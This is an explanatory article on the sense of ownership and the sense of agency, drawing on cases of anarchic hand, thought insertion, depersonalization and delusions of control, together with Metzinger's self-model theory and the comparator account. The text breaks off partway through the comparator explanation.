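# Losing Ownership or Agency: Thought Insertion, Anarchic Hand and Depersonalization

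## Ownership, agency and the experience of being a self directed at something

The *sense of ownership* is the experience that a body part, movement or thought is one's own. The *sense of agency* is the experience of initiating or controlling a movement or thought. Both are so constant that people notice them mainly when illness or injury disturbs them. In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2026) writes that work with patients with these disturbances did much to show that there is a specific experience of agency.

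Some people have an *anarchic hand*, which makes purposeful movements they did not intend, although they still recognise the hand as theirs. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala, writing in The Psychologist (2005), recalled taking one such patient, Mrs GP, to dinner with her family. During a conversation about her condition, her left hand picked up some leftover fish-bones and, much to her dismay, put them into her mouth. A little later she begged the hand not to embarrass her.

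In *thought insertion*, a person reports that a thought in their mind is not their own, and usually that someone else put it there. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher quotes a patient with schizophrenia who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and attributed them to a man named Chris. The patient said, "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't."

*Depersonalization* is a lasting or temporary feeling of detachment from one's body, thoughts, feelings or actions, in someone who knows that it is only a feeling. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2008) summarizes it as "I am a robot", which is his own wording and not a patient's. He uses the same sentence for *delusions of control*, in which people are convinced that an outside agent causes their movements, so the sentence alone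 is not enough to distinguish the two conditions.

These people remain conscious and aware of what is going on. Mrs GP, for example, could see where the fish-bones went. But their relation to a movement, a thought or their whole stream of experience has changed, and describing that change takes a few distinctions that everyday language lacks.

### Moving without starting the movement

When someone reaches for a cup, they experience ownership and agency together. Gallagher separates the two with the example of being pushed. If a stranger pushes you from behind and you stumble, you feel from the inside that it is your body moving. But the stranger started the movement, and you have no sense of having started it yourself. A patient whose arm is lifted by a doctor during an examination also experiences ownership without agency.

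Gallagher defines the sense of ownership as the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, and the sense of agency as the sense that I am the one causing or generating an action. He applies both to thoughts too, since a person can have the sense of generating a thought as well as the sense of undergoing it. Thought insertion raises the question of whether thinking resembles acting closely enough for this extension to work. Haggard points out that agency also comes in degrees, since people feel more or less in control of a machine, a horse, or their own lives.

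Haggard distinguishes the sense of agency, which is an experience, from the fact of who did what and from the *judgement of agency*, the explicit belief about who did it. Suppose someone opens a window to cool a stuffy room. It is a fact that this person opened it. As the air cools, the person may feel that they brought the coolness about. If asked, they will say "I did that", which is a judgement. These three normally agree, but a pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing just as the lights were about to change anyway may feel responsible for the change, which is a false positive. People can also cause an outcome and feel no responsibility for it.

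Judgements can also arise without any feeling behind them. Someone who comes home to find the front door locked may conclude "I must have locked it" by the same reasoning they would apply to a neighbour's door. This complicates research on patients, because what a patient says is always a judgement, and researchers have to infer the feeling from it. Asking healthy people doesn't give a clean standard for comparison either, because, as Haggard observes, "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it.

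On the leading account, the feeling of agency depends on a *comparator*, a mechanism that compares the predicted result of an action with the actual result and treats a match as a sign that the person caused it. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, doubts the evidence that motor control gives rise to any distinctive experience. If he is right, much of what researchers call the sense of agency may be judgement rather than feeling.

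### Two kinds of ownership

"Ownership" is also ambiguous, as the philosopher Miri Albahari noticed while working on early Buddhist texts. In *Analytical Buddhism* (2006), she argues that Western philosophy has tended to conflate two quite different things.

A toothache appears to the person who has it in a way it can appear to nobody else. Albahari calls this *perspectival ownership*, and it applies to thoughts, intentions, sensations and perceptions. In this sense, an observer owns the way a tree looks from where he or she is standing, but not the tree itself. The philosopher Dan Zahavi calls the same thing *for-me-ness*.

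*Personal ownership* is the further sense that the ache, the thought or the arm belongs to me, that it is part of what I am. *Mineness* is the usual word for this felt quality, over and above the experience's occurring in me. On Albahari's analysis it rests on identification: a person takes some aspect of body or mind to be "me", and so takes other things to be "mine". She suspects that most people could not pick it out by introspection unless they had at some point lost it. (She also sets aside a third sense, the one in which people own coats and houses by social convention. It matters here only because the English word "my" covers all of them.)

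The difference between perspectival and personal ownership is easier to see in someone who has only the first. Albahari's example is the *arahant*, the fully awakened person of the Buddhist texts. An arahant still feels physical pain that appears to nobody else, and still knows which robe and bowl are whose. But an arahant no longer has any sense that the body or the pain is "me" or "mine". In one dialogue, the Buddha asks his monks whether, if people gathered and burned the sticks and leaves in the grove, they would think, "These people are burning us." They would not, and he tells them to regard their own bodies and feelings in the same way. A later paper, *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism* (Albahari, 2014), describes perspectival ownership as emotionally neutral and personal ownership as carrying an emotional investment.

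It is uncertain whether anyone has ever reached the arahant's state, and Albahari calls its psychological possibility a contentious assumption. The distinction does not depend on that assumption, because it requires only a coherent description of one kind of ownership without the other. She also offers depersonalization as a real case, a claim that has to be judged by what patients report.

The ambiguity appears throughout the scientific literature. Gallagher defines the sense of ownership as the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, which is close to perspectival ownership. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review of the experimental work by Braun, Debener and colleagues, defines it as a feeling of mineness toward one's body parts, feelings or thoughts, which seems much closer to personal ownership. Two researchers who agree on everything a patient said could therefore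 disagree about whether the patient has "lost ownership" of a thought. The answer is almost certainly no in the perspectival sense, because a patient could not complain about a thought that did not appear to them, but it may well be yes in the personal sense.

### Metzinger's self-model

Ownership and agency concern particular things, such as an arm or a thought. People also have a more general experience of being someone and of being directed at something, as when they look at a book or decide to do something. Metzinger's self-model theory of subjectivity is the most elaborate account of how these fit together. *Précis* (Metzinger, 2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, gives a compact version of the theory.

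Metzinger begins with three properties of ordinary experience that need explaining. *Mineness* is the immediate sense that a leg, a thought or a decision belongs to me. *Selfhood* is the experience of being someone, and of being the same person over time. *Perspectivalness* is the fact that experience has a centre, a subject who looks out at the world and deals with it. He draws the boundaries wider than Gallagher does. For example, he lists "My volitional acts are always initiated by myself" under mineness, but in Gallagher's terms this is a statement about agency. So when Metzinger writes that a patient has lost mineness, he could mean either ownership or agency.

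To explain these properties, Metzinger introduces the *self-model*, a system's representation of itself as a whole. Its conscious part is the *phenomenal self-model*, which includes current bodily sensations, mood, and whatever the person is aware of thinking. He holds that the organism and its model of itself exist, but that there is no further thing, a self, that the model represents.

A case of phantom limb shows what he means. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated a man, Philip, who for years had felt his missing left arm as present but frozen. Ramachandran stood a mirror in a box so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left hand would have been, and asked him to move both hands. Philip cried out that he could feel his left elbow and wrist moving. When he shut his eyes, the arm felt frozen again. According to Metzinger, Philip's self-model moved, since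 he had no left arm to move.

A self-model does not have to be conscious. Metzinger's example is a four-legged robot that infers the layout of its body from the way its sensors respond to its motors. When it loses part of a leg, it revises the model and learns to limp. Metzinger calls this a self-model, but he does not think the robot experiences anything.

Metzinger's account also requires *transparency*. A representation is transparent when the person does not experience it as a representation, so its content seems simply real. This is nearly the reverse of the ordinary English sense, in which a transparent process is one that anybody can inspect. A reader holding a book sees the book but never encounters the brain process that carries this experience, which is nothing like a book. If the reader discovers that the book is a hallucination, it may start to seem like a product of the mind,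 and the representation has then become *opaque*. Believing Metzinger's theory is not enough to cause this change.

Transparency comes in degrees. The experience of having a body is normally fully transparent, whereas reasoning is usually opaque, because people can tell that they are working something out and might be wrong. Emotions can shift between the two. Trust in a friend can feel like direct knowledge of the friend's character until the friend does something terrible and the person recognizes that the trust was an opinion.

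Metzinger then applies this to the self-model, which people experience as themselves rather than as a model. He argues that the feeling of being someone consists entirely in this, provided the other conditions for consciousness are met. It follows that if the whole self-model became opaque, the experience of selfhood would vanish. This prediction is hard to test, since Metzinger also holds that a fully opaque conscious self-model never seems to occur. He admits that little is known about how the brain might produce a transparent self-model.

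### Deciding to get some juice

Philosophers have long held that mental states are directed at things, as a thought is about Canada or a wish is for rain. Metzinger adds that people can also represent this relation, so that they not only have a goal but experience themselves as having it. He calls a conscious representation of oneself as currently directed at an object or goal a *phenomenal model of the intentionality relation* (PMIR). It has a subject-component, S, which is the self-model; an object-component, O; and the relation between them, which he draws as an arrow from S to O.

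One of Metzinger's examples is the experience of "someone now deciding to get up and get some more juice." This person might be sitting on a sofa with an empty glass. S is the person's current self-model, which includes the weight of the legs on the cushions, a dry mouth and some reluctance to move. Because S is transparent, the person experiences it as simply how they are, not as a model. O is the goal. In a decision, he says, O represents a successfully completed bodily action, so here it would be something like having got up and fetched the juice, which hasn't happened yet. The third ingredient is the arrow, by which the person's brain represents S as directed, right now, at O. With that, the person experiences being the one who is going for juice.

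Without the arrow, there would still be a thirsty body, and there might still be a process steering it towards the kitchen. Metzinger thinks many animals are probably in this position, pursuing goals without ever representing that they pursue them. Human beings can also attend to the arrow itself. The person on the sofa may notice the decision to get up, change their mind, and stay put.

In the example, the legs and the thirst have mineness because they are part of S. Agency also requires a represented relation to a goal. In principle, then, a limb could drop out of S, or it could stay in S while moving towards a goal that the person never represented as their own.

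Metzinger classifies some patients' disowned thoughts and limbs, delusions of control and ordinary depersonalization as losses of mineness. He reserves the loss of perspectivalness for what he calls complete depersonalization and for certain mystical states. These are interpretations, and some are disputed. Gallagher, for example, takes thought insertion to be a problem with agency rather than ownership.

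The theory is also not entirely clear about how mineness gets lost. In his 2008 summary, Metzinger attributes the loss to the system's failure to integrate some content into the self-model. Braun and colleagues, working from the same theory, suggest that the content may instead have become too opaque. These would probably feel different. An arm that had merely fallen out of the self-model might look real but foreign, like someone else's arm, while an arm whose representation had turned opaque ought to seem less real, more like a picture of an arm. Patients' descriptions could in principle provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

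### Single and double dissociations

The distinctions drawn so far are conceptual. To find out whether two experiences can actually exist separately, researchers look for *dissociations*. In a *single dissociation*, a person loses one capacity or experience but keeps another. A *double dissociation* also requires the reverse pattern, usually in a different person.

The textbook example of a double dissociation comes from language. After a stroke, one patient may understand speech fairly well but hardly be able to produce it, while another talks fluently but understands little. The first case alone is a single dissociation, which could arise simply because speaking is harder than understanding, so that any damage to a shared language system would affect speaking first. This explanation doesn't work for both patients, since it is hard to see how each ability could be more vulnerable than the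 other. Together, the two cases suggest that speaking and understanding depend on at least partly different processes, although there are limits to how much such patterns can prove.

Researchers hope to learn which parts of the experience of being a self depend on each other by studying cases where one is lost and another remains. If people can lose the sense of agency over a movement but keep the sense of ownership, then ownership does not depend on agency. If the reverse also happens, neither depends on the other, which counts against any theory that treats them as a single feeling. Researchers could use the same reasoning to test whether people can lose personal ownership while keeping perspectival ownership, or whether a person can remain a subject of experience without representing a self directed at anything.

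In Gallagher's example of the shove, the person who stumbles has ownership of the movement without agency. The reverse would be agency without ownership. Braun and colleagues hold that each experience can occur in isolation, and one of their illustrations of agency is the feeling of being in control of a car. A driver has a sense of agency over the car and does not ordinarily feel it to be part of his or her body. But the driver controls the car by moving hands and feet, and owns those movements, so the example is only a partial counterpart to the shove. In a full reversal, a person would feel that they were directly moving an arm and also that the arm was not their own. It is harder still to say what the reversal would be for thoughts, since someone would have to feel both that they were producing a thought and that it belonged to somebody else.

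## Anarchic hand: purposeful movements the patient did not intend

Eleven days after an operation, nurses noticed that a 68-year-old woman was weak on her left side and had trouble walking. Her family said that for the previous three days she had been complaining about her left hand, which seemed to act on its own. She said it was as if someone "from the moon" were controlling it. She had woken several times to find it choking her. While she was awake, it unbuttoned her gown, crushed cups on her tray and fought her right hand when she answered the phone. She held it down with her right hand.

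The woman had had a stroke in the middle and rear parts of the body of the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain (Geschwind, Iacoboni and colleagues, 1995, *Alien hand syndrome*). Most patients with similar symptoms have wider damage, so her case was a rare chance to see what a lesion there does by itself.

Each half of the brain moves the opposite hand, but in most right-handed people the left half leads the planning of skilled movements for both hands. Its plans for the left hand must cross the corpus callosum to reach the right half. Geschwind and colleagues concluded that the stroke had cut the fibres that carry these plans. This explains why the left half could no longer direct the left hand, but not what set the hand moving or why it unbuttoned a gown instead of just twitching. The symptoms later went away.

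A severed connection between motor areas also does not explain what she felt. Her own description is the only evidence of that. She complained that she had lost control of her hand, not that it was someone else's, and her "as if" suggests that she was making a comparison. A person with a delusion of control might use nearly the same words and mean them literally.

### Two conditions with one name

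The name "alien hand" has caused much confusion. The French neurologists Brion and Jedynak introduced it in 1972, as *main étrangère*, for something quite different from anarchic hand. *The alien hand syndrome* (Aboitiz, Carrasco and colleagues, 2003) describes Brion and Jedynak's four patients, three with tumours at the back of the corpus callosum and one with a malformed blood vessel beside it. When these patients held either hand in the other, out of sight, they did not recognise the held hand as their own. Brion and Jedynak described no abnormal movements in any of them.

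Later neurologists used the English term "alien hand" for hands that moved against their owners' will, which Della Sala blames on a mistranslation. In 1998 he and Clelia Marchetti proposed calling a hand "anarchic" if it moves against the patient's will but the patient recognises it as their own, and reserving "alien hand" for the feeling that the hand does not belong to the patient. Clinicians now usually call that feeling asomatognosia, though "disowned limb" is a plainer name. By Della Sala and Marchetti's definition, Geschwind's patient had an anarchic hand. Some researchers still use "alien hand" for a third pattern, in which the hand moves by itself and the patient also fails to recognise it, so readers cannot tell from a paper's title which condition its patients had.

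Anarchic hand is convincing evidence that ownership can persist without agency, because patients freely acknowledge the hand as their own across hundreds of reported movements. The evidence for agency without ownership, which would complete a double dissociation, is much weaker. It comes from Brion and Jedynak's four patients, who failed to recognise one of their hands but made no abnormal movements with it. This suggests that they could control the hand, but it doesn't show that they felt themselves moving a hand that seemed foreign. They failed to recognise it while the other hand was holding it, when there was probably no action for them to feel they were performing.

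To complete the double dissociation, such a patient would have to move the unrecognised hand without looking at it and report both that they were moving it and that it was not theirs. Brion and Jedynak's patients may also only have had trouble identifying a hand by touch, with no disturbance of ownership. Damage at the back of the corpus callosum can prevent sensation from one hand from reaching the hemisphere that receives sensation from the other. These conditions therefore doubly dissociate control over a hand's movements from recognition of the hand, but so far there is clear evidence only that people can experience ownership without agency.

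Some patients fit neither description. Aboitiz and colleagues report a woman with a haemorrhage in the corpus callosum who, when asked to do something with one hand, did it with the other. The movement felt involuntary, and the examiners sometimes had to hold the hand still. For a time she also felt a small third hand on the back of her left one. She called it "the bad one" and said that it made her real left hand work against her right. She therefore attributed the unwanted movements to an extra hand rather than to another person. She mentioned the third hand only when the examiners asked her directly, and Aboitiz and colleagues suspect that other patients keep quiet about similar feelings.

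### Where the damage is

Neurologists usually divide the anarchic hand into frontal, callosal and posterior variants. The table shows the typical pattern of each, drawn mainly from *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2015), which reviews cases published between 1981 and early 2015.

| Variant | Usual damage | Typical signs |
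|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Inner surface of the frontal lobe, often with the front of the corpus callosum | Grasping and groping at nearby objects, compulsive handling of tools, a hand that sometimes fails to respond |
| Callosal | Corpus callosum | The two hands working against each other, clumsiness in tasks that need both, difficulty performing gestures with the left hand |
| Posterior | Parietal lobe and neighbouring areas towards the back of the brain | An arm that floats upwards, exploratory movements |

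The frontal variant has the best-developed explanation. The supplementary motor area (SMA), on the inner surface of each frontal lobe, helps turn a person's intentions into movements. The lateral premotor cortex, further out, is more involved in movements that respond to the surroundings. Della Sala supports this division with an experiment by Mushiake and colleagues, who trained monkeys to press buttons in a set order. Sometimes lights showed the monkeys which button came next, and sometimes they had to work from memory. The movements were the same either way, but SMA cells were more active when the monkeys relied on memory, and lateral premotor cells were more active when they followed the lights. If a stroke destroys the SMA on one side, the lateral system largely controls the opposite hand, and a cup or sleeve within reach may be enough to trigger a movement.

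In the callosal variant, the two hands often work against each other. One patient pulled his clothes on with his right hand and off with his left. Another could not settle on a television channel because the left hand pressed another button each time the right had chosen one. *Alien hand syndrome following corpus callosum infarction*, a case report and review, found such conflict in 19 of 31 patients with strokes in the corpus callosum.

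Della Sala doubts that a cut between the hemispheres is the basic cause, because some right-handed people have an anarchic right hand. Control of their right hand does not depend on signals crossing the corpus callosum, so such a cut could make only the left hand anarchic. He and his colleagues reviewed 39 cases and found that most had damage to the inner frontal lobe on the side opposite the anarchic hand. Geschwind's patient nevertheless shows that damage to the corpus callosum can be enough. To reconcile these findings, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed in *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand a longitudinal study* that a callosal lesion alone causes a short-lived condition and that the lasting form also requires frontal damage. The quick recovery of Geschwind's patient fits this proposal, but the case of the woman with the third hand does not, because her difficulties lasted at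 least seven months without any sign of lasting frontal damage.

The posterior variant is the least well understood. Patients with this variant often have poor feeling in the arm, and some neglect the left side of space, so it is difficult to separate a disturbance of agency from the effects of these sensory and attentional problems. One often-cited survey of hospital records found parietal involvement in all 14 patients whose symptoms came from a stroke or similar event. But the survey included anyone with involuntary movements whose limb felt "foreign" or seemed to have a will of its own, so it probably combined patients with anarchic hands and patients who felt that the hand was not theirs.

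### Three patients over several months, and forty-two in the literature

Given this variety, Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, looked for signs that cases have in common. They studied three right-handed patients whose left hands had become anarchic after right-hemisphere strokes. The hand of AA, a 78-year-old man, touched people and gripped things without letting go. The hand of BG, a 71-year-old woman, disturbed her right hand and sometimes wandered in the air as if looking for something. The hand of VR, a 47-year-old woman, went into a doctor's coat pocket during an examination. A neuropsychologist and a physiotherapist observed each patient for about a week at two and four months after the stroke, and AA again at seven months, and recorded about thirty possible signs.

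All three patients grasped at objects involuntarily, were clumsy in two-handed tasks and had trouble performing movements in sequence. Their arms also floated upwards at the first assessment. BG and VR, but not AA, had conflicts between their hands, and only VR spoke to her hand or about it as though it were a person. None of the three reported at any assessment that the hand felt alien.

When Pacella and colleagues laid the three patients' brain scans over one another, the lesions overlapped in just two voxels, the tiny cubes that make up a scan. They then compared each lesion with maps of fibres in healthy brains to estimate which long-distance fibres it was likely to have cut. All three patients had probably lost connections in the rear of the corpus callosum, between the frontal lobe and areas further back, and in the tract that descends from the cortex to the spinal cord. Pacella and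 colleagues suggest that the syndrome results from damage to a network that supports awareness of one's intention to move, and that strokes in many different places can disrupt this network.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but three patients cannot establish it. Large strokes cut many fibres, and the study had no comparison group with the same disconnections but no anarchic hand. The list of core signs is also uncertain. Moro and colleagues had already described one of the patients, VR, in 2015, and their table marks the floating arm as absent. They may have recorded a later stage, since Pacella and colleagues also found that the sign had gone by four months. Even so, whether VR counts as evidence for this core sign or against it depends on which paper one reads.

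Cardile, Campana and colleagues (2025), in *Post‑stroke disorders of ownership and agency, alien/anarchic hand syndrome*, followed one patient for longer and compared her with published cases. She was also a 68-year-old woman with an anarchic left hand, but her stroke had damaged nearly the whole corpus callosum and part of the inner right frontal lobe. Four weeks after the stroke, the hand was grasping at objects, groping at bed linen and interfering with her right hand. Once it went for her throat, and she immediately told the staff that it had acted against her will. She always recognised the hand as hers, although she held it down and spoke to it as if to another person. Eighteen months later, the grasping occurred occasionally each day rather than many times, and she could partly suppress it, though it still troubled her at meals.

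Cardile and colleagues searched four databases and found 42 stroke patients with uncontrollable hand actions and a published brain scan. They classified patients only by whether they had recognised the hand, regardless of the original diagnosis, and found that 34 had and eight had not. The corpus callosum was damaged in 33 patients and was the only damaged site in seven of them. Of the 15 patients followed for six months or more, two had recovered completely, and most of the others had frontal as well as callosal damage. Nine patients had recovered earlier. These figures broadly support Della Sala's distinction between a passing callosal form and a lasting one. They are not recovery rates, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and to keep seeing patients who are still unwell.

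The review's findings on ownership are more puzzling. Of the 26 patients with damage to the corpus callosum and another area, only one had lost ownership of the hand. By contrast, three of the seven patients with purely callosal damage had lost it, as had four of the nine whose corpus callosum was intact. These figures, from the review's own case table, count against Cardile and colleagues' statement that isolated callosal or parietal lesions tend to spare ownership. But the numbers are small, and a yes-or-no classification leaves out a good deal. One of the eight patients who lost ownership appears to be the woman with the third hand, who distinguished that hand from her real left one, so whether she disowned her left hand depends on what counts as disowning.

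All eight also had uncontrolled movements, because the review included only patients who had them. These patients had lost both agency and ownership, so they are not evidence that agency can exist without ownership. That evidence would have to come from patients who had lost only ownership.

### Asking a patient to rate her own movements

Almost all the evidence above comes from what patients happened to tell their doctors. In *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues studied a 26-year-old woman, LX, under more controlled conditions. Her left hand sometimes pulled her hair or "strangled" her at night, and took food out of her trolley in the supermarket. She could no longer feel the position of her left fingers, wrist or elbow. The arm felt strange to her, but she never said it was not hers.

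LX and eight healthy people placed their left hand behind a curtain and watched a hand on a screen. In one condition, they raised and lowered their index finger and saw it on live video. In another, they made the same movement but saw a recording of the hand lying still. In a third, they kept still but saw a recording of the finger moving. In the fourth, the experimenter lifted the finger with a string while they watched on live video. After 90 seconds of each condition, they rated statements about agency and ownership from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

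As expected, the healthy volunteers felt strong agency when they moved and saw the movement, and very little in the other conditions. LX's agency ratings stayed between −0.5 and +1 throughout. They were lower than the volunteers' ratings when she moved her finger and saw it move, and higher when the video was false. Her ratings were similar to theirs only when the experimenter moved her finger.

LX's sense of agency was abnormal even when her anarchic hand was making these voluntary movements, which suggests that her problem went beyond occasional unwanted movements. Jenkinson and colleagues attribute it to damage in the parietal lobe, where they think the brain monitors intentions and predictions about movement. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that someone who cannot feel where her hand is has little to go on besides the picture and may be partly guessing.

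Her ownership ratings were more surprising because they never rose above −1, well below those of the healthy group, although in conversation she had always acknowledged the hand as hers. Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that a rating scale may detect a weakened feeling of ownership that an interview misses, because the patient still explicitly judges the hand to be her own. However, the statements were about a hand on a screen, and with so little position sense LX had less reason than the others to connect the picture with her own body. It is hard to conclude more from one patient and a few questions.

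Other single-case experiments deal with how the unwanted movements come about. Moro and colleagues asked VR to rest her hands on a table while they moved objects towards her left hand. Some were harmless, such as a glass or an unlit candle, and some were dangerous, such as a broken glass or a lit candle. The hand stayed still more often for the dangerous objects. It never grasped the sharp part of the broken glass or of a knife, and it moved away from the flame. It was also less drawn to objects when she watched it in a mirror. So her brain was processing what the objects were and how to handle them safely, without her deciding anything.

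Brain imaging has not yet settled how such movements differ from voluntary ones. *Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) reports scans of a patient with a degenerative disease, in whom unwanted and voluntary movements of the same hand activated similar networks, but the unwanted ones also activated a region of the right frontal lobe. In an earlier study of a patient with parietal damage, unwilled movements activated only the primary motor cortex, while voluntary ones activated a much wider network. The two patients had different diseases and lesions, so both results may be right.

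### Eating an apple because it is there

Della Sala and his colleagues tested a man who noticed an apple and a knife on a corner of the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner asked whose apple it was, the man said, "Yours, I think." When asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here."

This is *utilization behaviour*, in which patients use objects in front of them in the normal way but at inappropriate times, without feeling that anything is wrong. The French neurologist François Lhermitte, who named it, put three pairs of glasses in front of one patient, one after another, and the patient ended up wearing all three. Della Sala's patient had damage to the SMA on both sides of the brain. Della Sala thinks damage to one side causes an anarchic hand and damage to both causes utilization behaviour. Other researchers have placed the critical damage for utilization behaviour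 elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

In both anarchic hand and utilization behavior, an object triggers a skilful action that the situation does not call for. Spoken commands can also trigger actions. One man with an anarchic left hand gripped an examiner's fingers and could not let go however hard he tried, but released them at once when the examiner told him to. Yet only patients with anarchic hands are dismayed by what happens. The philosopher Pacherie (2007) argues in *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* that neither of the two usual explanations of the sense of agency can account for this difference.

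The first explanation is the comparator. Movements in both conditions are accurate and well adjusted to their objects, so prediction and comparison seem to be working, and patients in neither group say that an outside force is moving them. She reasons that if the sense of agency came only from the comparator, both groups should feel the same about their actions.

The second explanation, self-narrative, is that people feel an action is theirs when it makes sense in light of their beliefs and goals. Pacherie considers several versions. One is that some people were always more inclined to disown their actions, but such people should be equally common among patients with an anarchic hand and patients with utilization behaviour. Another is that an anarchic hand involves a damaged narrative, but it would be odd for the damage to affect the story of only one hand. A more promising version is that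 patients with an anarchic hand have an intact narrative and reject actions that don't fit it, while patients with utilization behaviour have a damaged one and accept whatever they find themselves doing. Patients with utilization behaviour give impersonal reasons for their actions. They say that they thought they had to do it, or that the examiner wanted them to, and seldom mention a wish of their own.

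One could then combine the two explanations, so that the comparator supplies a basic feeling of agency and the narrative confirms or overrides it. Pacherie thinks this still leaves something out. Healthy people also do things they didn't mean to, like driving towards the office on a Saturday. Although these actions clash with their plans, people feel foolish about them but do not disown them. One patient's right hand also seemed to anticipate him, carrying out actions that he intended only afterwards. Those actions fitted his aims but did not feel like his.

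She proposes that a middle layer is missing, the system by which people form their own intentions and carry them out. Experiments in which electrical stimulation of the SMA gave patients an urge to move suggest that this layer contributes its own feeling. People with an anarchic hand can still form intentions but cannot impose them on that hand, so they experience their will as powerless. People with utilization behaviour have largely lost the ability to form intentions, so they have no will of their own for the action to go against. They tend to be apathetic unless something prompts them.

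The contrast between the groups and the point about people who lack a competing intention are convincing, but Pacherie's case against the comparator is less secure. She infers that it is intact because the movements are skilful and patients don't report outside control, and neither observation measures it directly. Monitoring may have failed in LX, whose sense of agency was abnormal even for voluntary movements. If so, Pacherie's argument would apply only to frontal cases. A defender of the comparator could also extend it to compare actions with what the person consciously intends. There would then be a mismatch in patients with an anarchic hand, but no conscious intention to compare with the action in those with utilization behaviour. This would change the theory considerably, however, and bring it close to Pacherie's own.

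### Metzinger on the missing causal history

Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, takes Geschwind's patient as a test of his theory. She could see and feel her arm moving, and he holds that these movements were part of her self-model and therefore hers in the sense of ownership. In his view, though, she had lost the ability to integrate into that model "the causal history of certain motor commands", the events in her brain that set the movements off. She therefore could not experience them as her own acts of will.

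Metzinger's account fits the main fact about the anarchic hand, which is that patients still feel the hand is theirs when they lose the sense of agency over its movements. It also fits the case of the man whose hand acted before he did. The movement suited his aims, but he did not feel like its author, so suiting one's aims is not enough to produce that feeling. On Metzinger's account, he lacked it because he never experienced the start of the movement as something he was doing.

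But "causal history" is too broad, because nobody is conscious of most of what leads up to a movement. A healthy person reaching for a cup is unaware of the signals travelling between the SMA and the motor cortex, and still feels that they are reaching. The part that matters must be much narrower, something like a representation of oneself as deciding or trying to move. Metzinger also goes too far when he adds that information about the events behind the movement was not available to the patient even as a fact about the world. Patients often work out the goal of an anarchic hand's movements by watching them. VR said of hers, "This left hand is stealing and this one is giving back." But patients don't know the goal from the inside, before the hand moves.

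Utilization behaviour raises a further difficulty for Metzinger's account. The man with the apple did not seem to represent himself as having decided to eat it either, since the only reason he could give was the apple. If failing to represent a decision were enough to make an action feel unwilled, he should have been as bewildered as Geschwind's patient. Metzinger's account can explain why she had no feeling of agency, but to explain why she felt opposed it needs Pacherie's addition, that she still had intentions of her own and could feel the hand going against them. This is compatible with his theory, because she could represent herself as directed at one goal, answering the phone, while a hand that still belonged to her self-model did something else.

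It is also unclear whether there was an intention to integrate. After a callosal stroke, the right hemisphere may form a goal that never reaches the left, which usually controls speech. In that case an intention exists but is missing from the patient's self-model, as Metzinger says. After frontal damage, an object may trigger the movement directly, without any intention that the self-model could lack. The patient would probably describe both cases in the same way. VR's avoidance of broken glass doesn't settle whether there was an intention, because a hand can avoid a sharp edge without anyone having intended to pick up the rest.

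Metzinger's claim that the movements were still owned rests mainly on the fact that patients like her don't deny that the hand is theirs. LX never denied it either, yet her ratings suggested that she felt little ownership, though her loss of sensation may fully explain this. Nobody asked Geschwind's patient how much the hand felt like hers while it was unbuttoning her gown, and a person can conclude that a hand is theirs simply because the arm is attached to their shoulder.

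## Delusions of control: movements felt to be made by someone else

One patient with schizophrenia said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them," and denied having anything to do with what the fingers did. Blakemore (2003), in *Touching on the cause of delusions*, quotes this report and notes that the actions can be as ordinary as picking up a cup or combing one's hair. Some patients say who or what controls their movements. Lane (2014), in *When Actions Feel Alien*, quotes one who said, "My grandfather hypnotized my brain and now he moves my foot up and down." Another blamed a computer in the brain for turning the patient to the left or right. Psychiatrists also call these experiences *passivity symptoms*, a wider term that includes thoughts and speech.

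*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a longer version of the pen report, which begins "It is my hand and arm which move". So this patient still acknowledged the limb as their own and denied only controlling it. Lane mentions another patient, who felt that outside forces were steering his movements but still experienced the movements as his own. Both reports suggest ownership without agency, as do those of people with an anarchic hand, but all of these reports may express a judgement rather than a feeling.

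An anarchic hand moves in ways its owner doesn't want, but the owner rarely blames anyone else. In a delusion of control, the movement feels like someone else's doing, even though, as *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* (Teufel, Kingdon and colleagues, 2010) emphasises, the patient often meant to make it. Geschwind's patient spoke of outside control with an "as if", but patients with delusions are more literal. According to *Bodily Self-Disturbances and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* (Giersch, Ferri and colleagues, 2025), people with schizophrenia usually leave out the "as if" when they describe strange bodily experiences, and some feel outside forces entering a particular part of the body.

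If patients intend these movements, they still experience themselves as directed at a goal, and they lack a sense of agency even though their body does what they want. But the reports are weak evidence that they intend them. The patient with the pen didn't say whether they had wanted to pick it up, and Lane describes the symptom as the experience of another force replacing one's own will, which suggests that the intention may feel foreign too. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask what the patient meant to do before the movement began.

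### The comparator

The psychologist Christopher Frith proposed the best-known explanation, which relies on the comparator. Suppose someone reaches for a pen 30 centimetres away. The motor areas of the brain send a command to the arm muscles and, at the same time, send a copy of it, the *efference copy*, to a predictive system, the *forward model*. From this copy, the forward model works out what the person should see and feel if the arm obeys. Signals then arrive from the eyes, skin and muscles, and the comparator takes the difference:

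error = actual feedback − predicted feedback

If the forward model predicts that the hand will travel 30 centimetres and it does, the error is zero and the person feels that they made the movement. If a doctor lifts the person's arm instead, the brain has sent no command and made no prediction, so all the feedback counts as error. On Frith's account, a delusion of control arises when the brain sends the command but predicts the movement badly. The hand travels 30 centimetres, as intended, but the forward model predicted only 10, so the other 20 seem like something that happened to the arm.

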